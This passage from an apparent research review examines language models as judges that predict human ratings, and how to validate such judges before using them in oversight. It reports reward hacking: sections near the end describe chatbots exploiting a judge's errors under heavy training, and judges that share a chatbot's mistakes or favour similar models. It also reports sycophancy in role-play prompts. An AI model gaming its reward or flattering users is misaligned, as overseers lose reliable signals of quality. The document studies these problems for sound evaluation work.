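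Some of the shift may come from adding any description, whatever its content. Schäfer and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o and Claude placebo profiles with a height, a star sign, a house number and a favourite colour. These sometimes changed the ratings more than real demographics did, though no particular star sign or house number had a consistent effect. A general reaction to profiles could explain why all five politeness shifts in the table are positive. It can't fully explain the offensiveness results, where the profile for White people lowered ratings and the one for Black people raised them.

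### Listing more attributes

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether a longer list of demographic facts, which describes a narrower group, produces better predictions. It tried every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It measured agreement with people's ratings on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, with partial credit for near misses.

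Agreement was usually highest when the prompt gave one to three attributes, and the full list was never best. On toxicity, where profiles helped most, Mistral 7B's agreement rose from 0.276 with no profile to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile. Adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to 0.101.

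The researchers compared the best combination of each size, which favours sizes with many combinations. Eight attributes give 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so a set of three is more likely to score well by luck. But there are 70 sets of four, and the toxicity results still peaked at three or fewer attributes, which suggests that longer lists made the predictions somewhat worse. The model may exaggerate the shift for each attribute, and these shifts may partly add up, as they seem to for the Black and female profiles on offensiveness.

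It was also hard to tell in advance which attributes would help. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ranked the attributes by how strongly they predicted differences between people's ratings, and again by how well each worked in a prompt. None of the 25 correlations between the two rankings was statistically significant, though some rankings contained only five attributes.

On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that improved agreement, raising Qwen's from 0.205 to 0.256. But about three quarters of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings come from White people, so overall agreement could easily have risen even if it fell for everyone else, including Black raters.

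These results concern demographic labels only, so they don't contradict the gains that Park and colleagues got from interviews.

### Reward models and less educated Southerners

Elle found a very different default in seven open reward models from about 2023. For each question in OpinionQA, she turned the models' scores for the possible answers into probabilities with the formula

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{e^{r(\text{answer})}}{\sum e^{r}}$$

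where the sum covers all the answers, and compared them with each group's answers using the earth mover's distance. The best-matched people were Southern Americans with less formal education.

Some models matched people much better than others did, but they tended to do better and worse on the same groups. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

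Elle then tried to correct the bias with three kinds of prompt: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question about the trait followed by its answer. None worked reliably, and most models matched the groups better without them. In a separate test of whether models prefer stereotyped sentences, the prompts made two of the five models more likely to prefer them and one less likely.

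Elle's best-served group differs from the college-educated raters that Occhipinti and colleagues found. The age of the models could be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, because newer instruction-tuned models were also closest to less educated people on offensiveness. The tasks also differ, and someone can have typical reactions to rude comments but unusual opinions about immigration. Sun and colleagues point out that Santurkar and colleagues, who also used survey opinions, had found language models closest to people who were lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. That finding is closer to Elle's and comes from the same dataset.

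The way Elle turned scores into probabilities may matter too. A reward model's scores are meant for ranking replies, and their size may not reflect how many people hold a view. Suppose a model gives four ordered answers nearly equal scores, so each gets a probability of 25%. A group that divides 30, 30, 20 and 20 will have a match score of 0.93, while one that divides 60, 30, 10 and 0 will have 0.67. Models with fairly flat probabilities would therefore all appear closest to the most divided groups, even if the models had no opinions in common. Checking whether each model's highest-scored answer was also the group's most common answer would help to rule this out.

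Neither result shows that one group is best served for every kind of judgement. A developer would have to test a judge on the kind they need before using it.

### Other countries and languages

People's reactions to offensive language differ across regions. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) found that these differences remained after accounting separately for age, gender and socio-economic status. Giving everyone a definition of "offensive" reduced the differences but didn't remove them. A language model that matches Americans' judgments could therefore be wrong about people elsewhere. *D3CODE* (2024) provides data to check this, with offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries.

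Naming a country seems to produce errors much like those from naming a race. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models were told to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell among those of Catholic European countries on a standard map of the world's values. Naming a country moved the average answer only part of the way to that country's actual average, and the answers varied much less than real people's.

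*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated answers differed between countries. The study used four open models, six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries, and a personality test in three. When the prompt named only the country, the simulated differences were 184% to 501% of the real ones. With detailed personas, they fell to between 14% and 59%, even though these personas usually matched each country's own answers better.

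The percentages make the distortion sound larger than it is, because the measure grows roughly with the square of the differences between countries. When the researchers made the real differences 1.5 times as large, the measure rose to between 231% and 254%. A score of 501% therefore corresponds to differences a little over twice the real size, and 14% to differences a bit more than a third of it. Some of the flattening came from the design of the detailed personas, whose traits were drawn from a list that ignored the country. The measure could also still be a perfect 100% if Kenya's answers looked like Germany's and Germany's like Kenya's.

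Naming a country moves the average answer too little and still exaggerates the differences between countries. Both can happen when a model gives everyone in a country the same answer. If all simulated Kenyans choose 3 and all simulated Germans choose 4, the averages are only one point apart but the answers don't overlap at all, whereas real answers would overlap a lot.

Chae and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, but the prompt's language can also matter, at least for reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that several reward models scored inconsistently across languages. One built on Qwen was most consistent when prompted in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent in English. The likely reason is the mix of languages in their original training data, but this is a hypothesis. A reward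 model used as a judge may work less well for a Hindi speaker in Delhi than for an English speaker there.

### How little a label says about one person

A judge that predicts a group's ratings perfectly may still do badly on its individual members, because most disagreement is within groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on POPQUORN, DICES and D3CODE in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's ratings of the same text, or more than 1.7% on DICES. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

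Some apparent group differences may really be differences between a few individuals. In *Who and What?* (2026), no characteristic of POPQUORN's offensiveness raters still mattered once the statistical model accounted for how strict or lenient each person generally was. If a few of the roughly 30 Black raters were unusually strict and each rated dozens of comments, the whole group would look strict. The groups may still differ, because real differences are hard to detect with so few people. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised toxicity ratings to the raters' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined. To its authors' knowledge, DICES is the only dataset with many raters per text.

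Demographics can still help predict a group's average, because individual differences tend to cancel out. Suppose a demographic profile cuts the squared error in a judge's estimate of people's expected ratings from 0.02 to 0.01, and unexplained individual variation adds 0.20. For one person, the total error falls from 0.22 to 0.21, which is hard to notice. For the average of 80 people, the individual variation shrinks to 0.20/80, or 0.0025, and the total error falls from 0.0225 to 0.0125.

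Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in nine models that they prompted with and without profiles. With profiles, accuracy for individuals rose only from 58.7% to 58.9%, while squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230 for groups and from 0.191 to 0.132 for all raters of a text. Having the model write out how the text might strike someone with that profile lowered the error for all raters slightly further, to 0.128.

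Some of that improvement had little to do with differences between groups. Before predicting the person's rating, each model estimated what people in general would think of the text. That estimate shouldn't depend on who the rater is, but it became more accurate when the prompt included a profile. This fits the politeness results of Occhipinti and colleagues, where profiles helped mainly by correcting ratings that were too low for everyone.

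## How models compare with people at estimating others' views

A model judge that often gets Tom wrong might still do better than a person guessing his views, because people find this hard too. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand someone better when they try to imagine that person's perspective. When the researchers described some of the tests to 336 people, 68% predicted that telling participants to do this would make them more accurate.

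Participants told to try to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate overall than those who got no such instruction, by 0.23 standard deviations. Both groups identified emotions from photographs, tried to spot fake smiles and predicted what partners and strangers would like. Since everyone was already trying to predict what someone else thought or felt, the result means that trying harder to imagine the other person's view didn't add insight, not that people have no insight into each other.

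In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements. The couples had been together for ten years on average.

| What the predictor did first | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Wrote about a day in the partner's life | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
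| Asked the partner about half the statements | 0.65–0.66 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked the partner about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking the partner helped a lot, but only on the statements the couple had discussed. The survey's designers had chosen statements whose answers were largely unrelated, so one answer revealed little about the others. The predictors hardly noticed the improvement, rating their confidence at 7.3 out of 10 without asking and 7.6 after asking about everything. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review, also concludes that asking directly is the most widely effective method and that people seldom notice how well it works.

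Knowing what people generally think can raise a predictor's correlation across statements, though it doesn't seem to have helped much here. In an earlier experiment with similar statements, predictions for a partner correlated with the real answers at 0.33, and predictions for a stranger at only 0.07. Similarity between partners doesn't fully explain the predictors' accuracy either. In the last experiment, when predictors hadn't asked, their own opinions correlated with their partners' at 0.31, well below the 0.50 for their predictions.

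### Starting from one's own view

In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) attribute many of people's errors in estimating others' views to how they guess. People start from their own view and move away from it in small jumps, checking after each one whether the result is plausible for the other person. They stop at the first plausible answer, which is usually still too close to their own view.

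One of their experiments used answering-machine messages that could be sincere or sarcastic, such as a man telling a friend how hilarious a comedian was. Students first read whether the man had loved or hated the show. Some then judged whether he meant the message sarcastically, and others predicted how the friend, who didn't know what the man thought of the show, would take it. On a scale from −1 (not sarcastic) to 1 (sarcastic), the students' own readings averaged 0.61 when he had hated the show and −0.52 when he had loved it, a gap of 1.13. The predictions for the friend averaged 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. The friend would hear the same message either way, so the gap should have been zero, but predicting the friend's view reduced it by a little less than half.

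People relied more on their own view when they had to answer quickly, and less when they were rewarded for accuracy. But relying less on one's own view improves a prediction only if what replaces it is more accurate. Eyal and colleagues found that perspective-taking often made people less self-centred without making them more accurate. They also cite a study in which spouses would have predicted each other's answers better by always giving their own. Language models can fail similarly when a persona moves the answer away from the model's default and towards a stereotype.

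### Estimating a group's average

Amin and colleagues compared people and models on an easier task. Instead of predicting one person's answer, both had to estimate the average answer in a group. If $Y_h(x)$ is the judgement that person $h$ makes of item $x$, the target for group $g$ is

$$f^*(x,g) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim g}[Y_h(x)]$$

For a yes/no question such as whether a comment is toxic, this is the share of the group who would answer yes.

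A researcher can estimate that share by asking a few members whether they find the comment toxic, by asking people what percentage of the group would, or by asking a model for the percentage. If the researcher averages $k$ answers of the same kind, the expected squared error is

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{\mu^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\gamma V}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}}_{\text{reducible variance}}$$

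Here $\mu$ is how far the answers are from the truth on average, $V$ is how much individual answers vary around their average, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the errors of two answers. Collecting more answers shrinks only the last term. If everyone who estimates women's views has picked up the same wrong idea from the same films, averaging more of their estimates won't remove that error.

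Suppose, in an invented example, that 70% of women find a comment toxic. Using one woman's yes-or-no verdict to estimate that share gives either 100% or 0%. This estimate is right on average, but its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A model's answers average 80%, with a variance of 0.0025 and independent random errors. Its 10-point bias adds only 0.01 to its expected squared error. People who estimate the percentage guess 55% on average, with a variance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.25 between their errors.

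| Source of the estimate | 1 answer | 5 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's own verdicts | 0.210 | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| People estimating the percentage | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| The model | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

One answer from the model is about as accurate here as the average of 17 women's verdicts. With 20 verdicts, the women's average is slightly more accurate, and it keeps improving as more are added, while the model stays about 10 points off. In general, one model estimate is more accurate than one direct verdict whenever the model's squared bias plus its variance is smaller than the variance of opinion within the group. A consistent model therefore has the biggest advantage when a group is divided and the researcher can collect only a few ratings.

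### What one model estimate was worth

Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments. About 54 women and 54 men had rated the toxicity of each comment, and the researchers recruited non-binary people to do the same, about 15 per comment. Other people estimated what percentage of each group would find each comment toxic, and so did models including GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS. Neither these people nor the models saw the ratings.

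One estimate of women's views from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. For all three groups, the model's estimate was also more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic. The models' estimates were less biased and varied less, though some models overestimated.

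Matching the accuracy of three to five ratings is a low bar. On a comment that divides women 70:30, an estimate that accurate would typically miss the true share by 20 to 26 points. The comparison mainly shows how little can be learned about a percentage from a few yes/no answers. Beating people who estimated the percentage themselves is more impressive, since they had the same task as the model.

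Averaging more human estimates reduced the error quickly at first, but the gains then levelled off, as the formula predicts when people share errors. Extra answers from the same model helped only a little because they were nearly identical. Combining models from different families reduced the error modestly, but the combination was often still less accurate than the best single model. Choosing the right model mattered more, and people could outperform a poorly chosen one.

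People were worse at estimating the views of a group they didn't belong to, especially when women estimated men's views. GPT-OSS had about the same error for both groups. Amin and colleagues suggest that a person's identity affects both whom they know and how they interpret a comment, so these two sources of bias tend to shift estimates in the same direction. If each lowers an estimate by 10 percentage points, the squared bias is 0.04, compared with 0.02 if the two were squared separately and then added. A model's biases come from different stages of training and may be less likely to shift estimates in the same direction.

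Their evidence for that explanation is indirect and comes from comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For Gemma 3 12B, instruction tuning raised the average bias from about 1 point to 10 and cut the variance from 0.033 to 0.001. The tuned models were still more accurate on a single answer, but when averaging many answers, a base model's lower bias could matter more than the tuned model's lower variance.

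Two other studies found that models predict average ratings well. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated more closely with the average human rating than those of 29 out of 36 participants did. Averaging even two people's ratings removes a lot of noise, however, and GPT-5 did only about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants. This is lower than the earlier figure of three to five, but the two figures measure different things because a correlation ignores errors in overall level. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 explained 89% of the variance in how appropriate people on average found the behaviour in 555 everyday situations.

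### Narrower and rarer groups

The models did worse on some smaller groups. Amin and colleagues tested 16 models on DICES, the collection of safety ratings. All 16 made larger errors for college-educated women than for college-educated people in general, and even larger errors for college-educated Black and Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups, such as Black raters, than for more common ones, such as White raters.

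Some of this increase probably comes from the human data. The part of DICES the researchers used has just over 100 usable raters, so a group defined by education, gender and ethnicity must be small. If opinion is split 70:30, the average of 100 raters has an expected squared error of 0.002, while the average of ten has 0.021. The researchers treat the recorded average as exact, so they count noise in that average as bias in the model. The same problem affects the comparison between non-binary people (15 raters per comment) and women (54).

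Noise can't explain every result, though. Several models made smaller errors as the group narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high school education. These men may have written much of the text that models learn from, so a group's size is only a rough guide to how well a model will predict its views.

A model could have a low error even if it gave the same estimate for two groups, so low error doesn't show that it can tell them apart. Amin and colleagues therefore calculated the difference between two groups' ratings of each comment and correlated it with the difference that people or models had predicted.

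| Groups compared | People estimating their own group | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.27 | up to 0.34 |
| Men and non-binary people | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the larger reasoning models |
| Women and non-binary people | 0.08 | none clearly above zero |

The human estimators were significantly better than several models at predicting how the views of men and non-binary people differed, and only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close. For women versus men, no difference between people and models was significant. Women and non-binary people mostly agreed, so there was little difference to predict. Even the best correlations were low, partly because the difference between two averages is noisy when one of them comes from 15 people.

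### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

Step-by-step reasoning often made the models' estimates worse. Amin and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found that the models tended to shift from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to judging whether it met the definition of toxicity, a change the researchers call criterion drift.

Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, reasoning that the insult was aimed at men rather than non-binary people. The real figure was 89%. The model could be right about whom the comment targeted and still misjudge how people reacted to its hostility.

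On these comments, reasoning mostly lowered the estimates, so whether it helped depended on the model's initial estimate. On average, 63% of non-binary raters found a comment toxic. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B estimated 79%, so reasoning brought it closer to the raters' figure. Qwen3 32B started at 61% and GPT-5.4 nano at 59%, so reasoning moved them further away. More reasoning could also make a model worse at distinguishing between groups. GPT-5.1's correlation for women and men was 0.34 with moderate reasoning and 0.20 with high reasoning.

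This evidence comes from one kind of judgement and a small, informal reading of the models' reasoning, and newer models may behave differently. But criterion drift is a particular risk for model judges because their prompts usually contain a rubric. A rubric that defines a good reply can lead the model to apply that definition even when the task is to predict what Tom or his group would think. A developer can check for this by comparing the model's average prediction with people's average rating, with reasoning turned on and off.

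### Current models and European surveys

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested how well more recent models estimate the differences between groups within a country and its national average. He trained an open-weight model on more than 12 million published sets of group results from about 40 countries, such as the share of each age band that chose each answer. He then compared it with Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and a statistical baseline. The baseline ignores the question's content and shifts the national result by the group's typical difference on earlier questions with the same answer format.

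| | Direction of group difference correct | Error on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imam's model | 84.3% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.9% | 3.3% |
| Statistical baseline | 76.8% | |

(The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result.)

The first column covers 382 differences that were too large to be sampling noise, from surveys whose earlier editions were in the training data. The three language models' scores on these differences were not significantly different. The Claude models often predicted that a group would match the national figure exactly, which counted as half right. When they predicted a difference, they got its direction right 87% to 88% of the time. On questions with new wording, both Claude models were more accurate than the specially trained model, so a current general-purpose model can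 estimate group differences well without extra training.

All the models received the national result for the same question, which removes most of the difficulty. On another set of held-out questions, using the national figure for every group gave an error of only 5.6%, and Imam's model reduced it to 4.5%. A developer who wants to know how groups will rate a new chatbot reply has no national figure to start from. The study included no human estimates, so it doesn't show whether the models are better than people at this task. Imam founded the company that sells a product based on the model. He doesn't name the data sources, so other researchers can't reproduce the results exactly.

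### Answering as the person or about the person

A prompt can tell a model to be Tom or ask it what Tom would think. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested both wordings with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one with a delta and one without, and asked eight models about each reply separately.

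In the first-person version, the model played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. Agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In the observer version, the model predicted whether the poster had changed their mind. All eight models were more likely to predict no change in this version than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shifted the most, from accepting about 80% of the replies as the poster to predicting success for about 20% as an observer. The true figure was 50% in both cases. The new wording mainly changed the kind of mistake it made, from predicting too many changes of mind to predicting too few, while its error rate rose only from 45.6% to 46.8%.

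Chen and colleagues attribute the first-person result to sycophancy. A model playing the poster receives the argument as a message addressed to it, and its training encourages it to agree with whoever is talking to it. The observer prompt removes that pressure. With that prompt, most features of the text, such as the length of the original post, also had more similar effects on models' and people's answers. The exception was the length of the reply, whose effects on models and people differed more than before.

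The low agreement is partly due to the task. The models knew nothing about the poster except the post, and a poster who ignored a good reply may already have been convinced by another one. The study didn't test human predictors, who might have done just as badly. The even split between successful and unsuccessful replies is also artificial. On a forum where most replies fail, the observer prompt's bias towards "no change" could make it look much more accurate, even if it were no better at distinguishing who was persuaded.

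Other evidence also favours asking a model about people over having it role-play them, at least for groups. Models give more accurate percentages for a group's answers when they state them directly than when they role-play the group, and Amin and colleagues asked for the percentage directly. To learn which works better for one person, a developer would need to test both wordings against that person's real ratings.

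### Why success with averages doesn't carry over to individuals

Estimating a group's average view is easier than estimating one member's view because individual differences cancel out in the average. Suppose again that 70% of women find a comment toxic. A model that estimates this share exactly has no error for the group. If it has no other information about a particular woman, its best estimate is a 70% chance that she finds the comment toxic, and its expected squared error for her is 0.21. The model in the earlier example, which answers about 80%, has an expected squared error of 0.2225 for her. A perfect estimate of the group would therefore reduce that model's error for individuals by only 6%.

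A personalised judge has to predict how people differ in their verdicts on the same situation. Those differences are also why one woman's verdict is a poor estimate of the average. GPT-4.5's 89% was for predicting how average ratings differ between situations, so a program that predicted the true average for every person would score 100% on that test without distinguishing between people.

Amin and colleagues also describe the group average as a fundamentally easier target than individual simulation, and suggest this is one reason demographic personas have had mixed results at predicting individuals. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gives an example from the European Social Survey. According to Imam's summary, the models relied on assumptions based on a respondent's country, and further details about the respondent did not change those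 assumptions.

The comparison with human ratings also reverses when the target is one person. A model may well estimate what irreligious people think of a reply better than Tom's rating does, since his rating is one noisy sample of their views. But his rating directly measures what Tom himself thinks, and its main error is his own inconsistency. The couples' experiment supports this, since five minutes of asking helped people estimate their partner's views more than ten years together did.

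## What should be shown before such a judge is used in oversight

A developer can use predicted human judgements to score a chatbot's replies during training, to test a model before release, or to stand in for a person or panel that isn't available. Each use needs a different kind of prediction.

A judge used to train a chatbot that gives everyone the same replies must be able to estimate what share of people would prefer one reply to another. If the chatbot adapts to each user, the judge must be able to tell which of two replies that particular user would prefer.

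A release test usually estimates how many people in each group would find a model's replies harmful or useless. Errors about individuals can cancel out in that estimate, but a bias shared by all the predictions will remain. If most people would not mind a reply but a few would find it intolerable, the developer needs to know the spread of views as well as the average.

A judge that stands in for one person must correctly predict that person's verdict on the case at hand. If it stands in for a panel, its predictions must also split the way the real members' verdicts would. Suppose nine people are drawn at random from a population split 70:30 on a question. If the judge predicts the more likely answer for each of them, its panel will be unanimous, but nine real people would all agree only about 4% of the time.

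### Training seeks out the judge's errors

Most studies test model judges on a fixed set of replies. In training, the replies change in response to the judge's scores, so an error that was rare in testing can become common.

In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a chatbot can give three replies, which 90%, 60% and 40% of people would accept. It starts by giving the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The judge gives 60% weight to the share of people who would accept a reply and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as a flattering opening, that only the third reply has. The scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. If a researcher tests this judge on random pairs of different replies, it will be right 92% of the time, because it errs only on pairs that include the third reply, which seldom comes up.

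With the usual formula for reward training, the results depend on $\beta$, the strength of the training:

| β | How often the chatbot gives the third reply | Average score | People who accept the average reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 74% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 82% |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 78% |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 47% |

The chatbot improves with light training but gets much worse with heavy training. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would think the chatbot was still improving.

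This is called over-optimisation. To measure it, Gao and colleagues (2023) used one fixed reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its choices, optimised against those, and scored the results with the original. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the true score first rose with the square root of $K$ and then fell, where $K$ measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point.

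Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data to this picture. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the judge learned from $M$ comparisons, the most that training can gain is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all replies that could answer a given prompt. At first, quadrupling $K$ doubles the possible gain. Then the data become the limit, and that limit rises very slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it only from 4.7 standard deviations to 5.2. Training any harder can't raise the limit, and it gives the chatbot more opportunities to exploit the judge's errors.

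In their experiments, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. But a 70-billion-parameter reward model made all the choices. The researchers added random noise to some of them but didn't use raters with different tastes. A judge that has to predict Tom, or a divided public, starts with errors that these experiments leave out.

The problem persists with newer methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, and notes that it can appear before training completes one pass through the data. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the judge is on the replies that training produces, especially those the judge scores highest.

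### Unfamiliar questions and shared mistakes

Oversight matters most for outputs unlike anything people have rated before, such as an AI agent's plan for a task that no agent could do last year. Nobody has rated the plan, so there is no item mean to fall back on, and Tom's record may contain nothing similar. Results on economic games suggest that model judges are weakest in this situation.

A developer could have several models judge each output, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. That works only if they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. For questions with two possible answers, it can be written as

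$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose a judge and a chatbot are each right 90% of the time. With independent errors they would agree on 82% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, $k$ is 0.5 and both are wrong on 5.5%. The judge then shares more than half of the chatbot's mistakes instead of a tenth of them.

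Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version with known answers, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy (the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65).

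They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, which makes better judges less likely to solve the problem. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the trend may have changed. The questions also had right answers, whereas Tom's opinion of a reply is a matter of taste. But a shared default could do similar damage there. If a judge and a chatbot both favour technology more than people do, the judge will predict approval for replies that people would mark down.

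### The tests, in order

The developer should first write down whose judgement the model has to predict, about what, and whether the target is one person, an average or a spread. Researchers often leave this vague. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 persona studies in *Whose Personae?* and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. In their checklist, they ask researchers to state the task, the population and where the personas came from. Writing down the target in advance also prevents the developer from seeing the results and then choosing whichever target the judge predicted best.

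Next, the judge has to predict a person's labels more accurately than the item mean and the person's own most frequent label do. Several people need to rate every reply in the test set to provide an item mean, even if the judge will later work on replies that nobody has rated. Swapping the personas is an easy extra check. If accuracy doesn't fall when the judge receives Ruth's description in place of Tom's, the judge isn't using the descriptions to tell them apart.

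Some participants should rate some of the replies again a few weeks later to show how often people match their own verdicts. If they match them 95% of the time, 70% accuracy is poor for the judge, but if they match them only 72% of the time, it is excellent. The developer can't take this rate from another kind of question, such as the survey items that Ahn and colleagues used.

The developer should test the judge on people, questions and topics that were not used to build it. Testing on new people shows whether the judge has merely memorised its raters, and testing on new topics shows whether it can extrapolate. The developer should also test the two together, because a judge can pass each test separately and still fail when a new person rates a reply on a new topic, which is the usual situation in oversight.

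An evaluation should report results separately for each group, along with the number of people in each. A judge that is right 72% of the time overall could be right 75% of the time for 85% of people and 55% of the time for the other 15%.

The judge's stated confidence also has to be well calibrated, and the judge should be able to pass a case to a person when its confidence is low. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes how to set the confidence threshold below which this happens. The developer collects human verdicts, counts the judge's errors among the cases above each possible threshold, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. This limit can be well above the observed rate. For example, GPT-4 was confident about 120 PRISM pairs and wrong on 10% of them, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate was about 16%.

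For numerical ratings, conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single score. In its simplest form, the developer compares the judge's predictions with a set of human ratings and finds how far off the judge is at most in 90% of cases. If that distance is 35 points, a prediction of 60 becomes a range from 25 to 95, which is so wide that the developer should ask Tom. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested nine versions of the method on three model judges. The share of ranges that contained the human rating approached the intended 90% as the set of human ratings grew. But that 90% is an average, so the ranges could contain the right answer 95% of the time for most people and only 62% of the time for an unusual 15%. Both methods also assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set them up, and training a chatbot against the judge breaks that assumption.

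Rewording a question can show that a verdict depends on something irrelevant. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. These were the models' own stances, and predictions about a named person might be steadier. People's answers also change with the wording, so a judge's predictions should change when people's answers do, and by about as much.

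The developer should repeat all of this after every update to the model or the prompt. Checking accuracy alone isn't enough, because a new version can be more accurate and still give less varied answers, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with demographic personas.

Real people should also keep rating a sample of the chatbot's output while the judge is in use. If a bad reply makes up 2% of the output, 149 random samples are needed for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. In the earlier example, moderate training raised the bad reply's share to 23%, at which point 12 samples are enough. Sampling after training has begun is therefore an efficient way to find the judge's errors, if the developer acts on them before training continues.

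### How many judgements it takes

To estimate an accuracy of about $p$ to within $d$ either way, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent judgements. For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of five points, that is 323. Comparing two groups takes far more, because both estimates are uncertain and the developer wants a good chance of noticing a real gap. The number needed in each group is

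$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For accuracies of 70% and 65%, that is about 1,370 judgements per group.

These figures assume that every judgement comes from a different person. If Tom supplies 20 of them, they aren't 20 independent pieces of evidence, because a judge that misreads Tom will tend to be wrong about him repeatedly. With $m$ judgements per person, the total has to rise by a factor of

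$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's successes on two verdicts by the same person. If the judge's true accuracy is 70% on average and varies from person to person with a standard deviation of ten points, $\rho$ is about 0.05.

| Judgements per person | Estimating 70% to within 5 points | Detecting 70% against 65%, in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 people, 323 judgements | 1,370 people, 1,370 judgements |
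| 20 | 32 people, 640 judgements | 134 people, 2,680 judgements |
| 100 | 20 people, 2,000 judgements | 82 people, 8,200 judgements |

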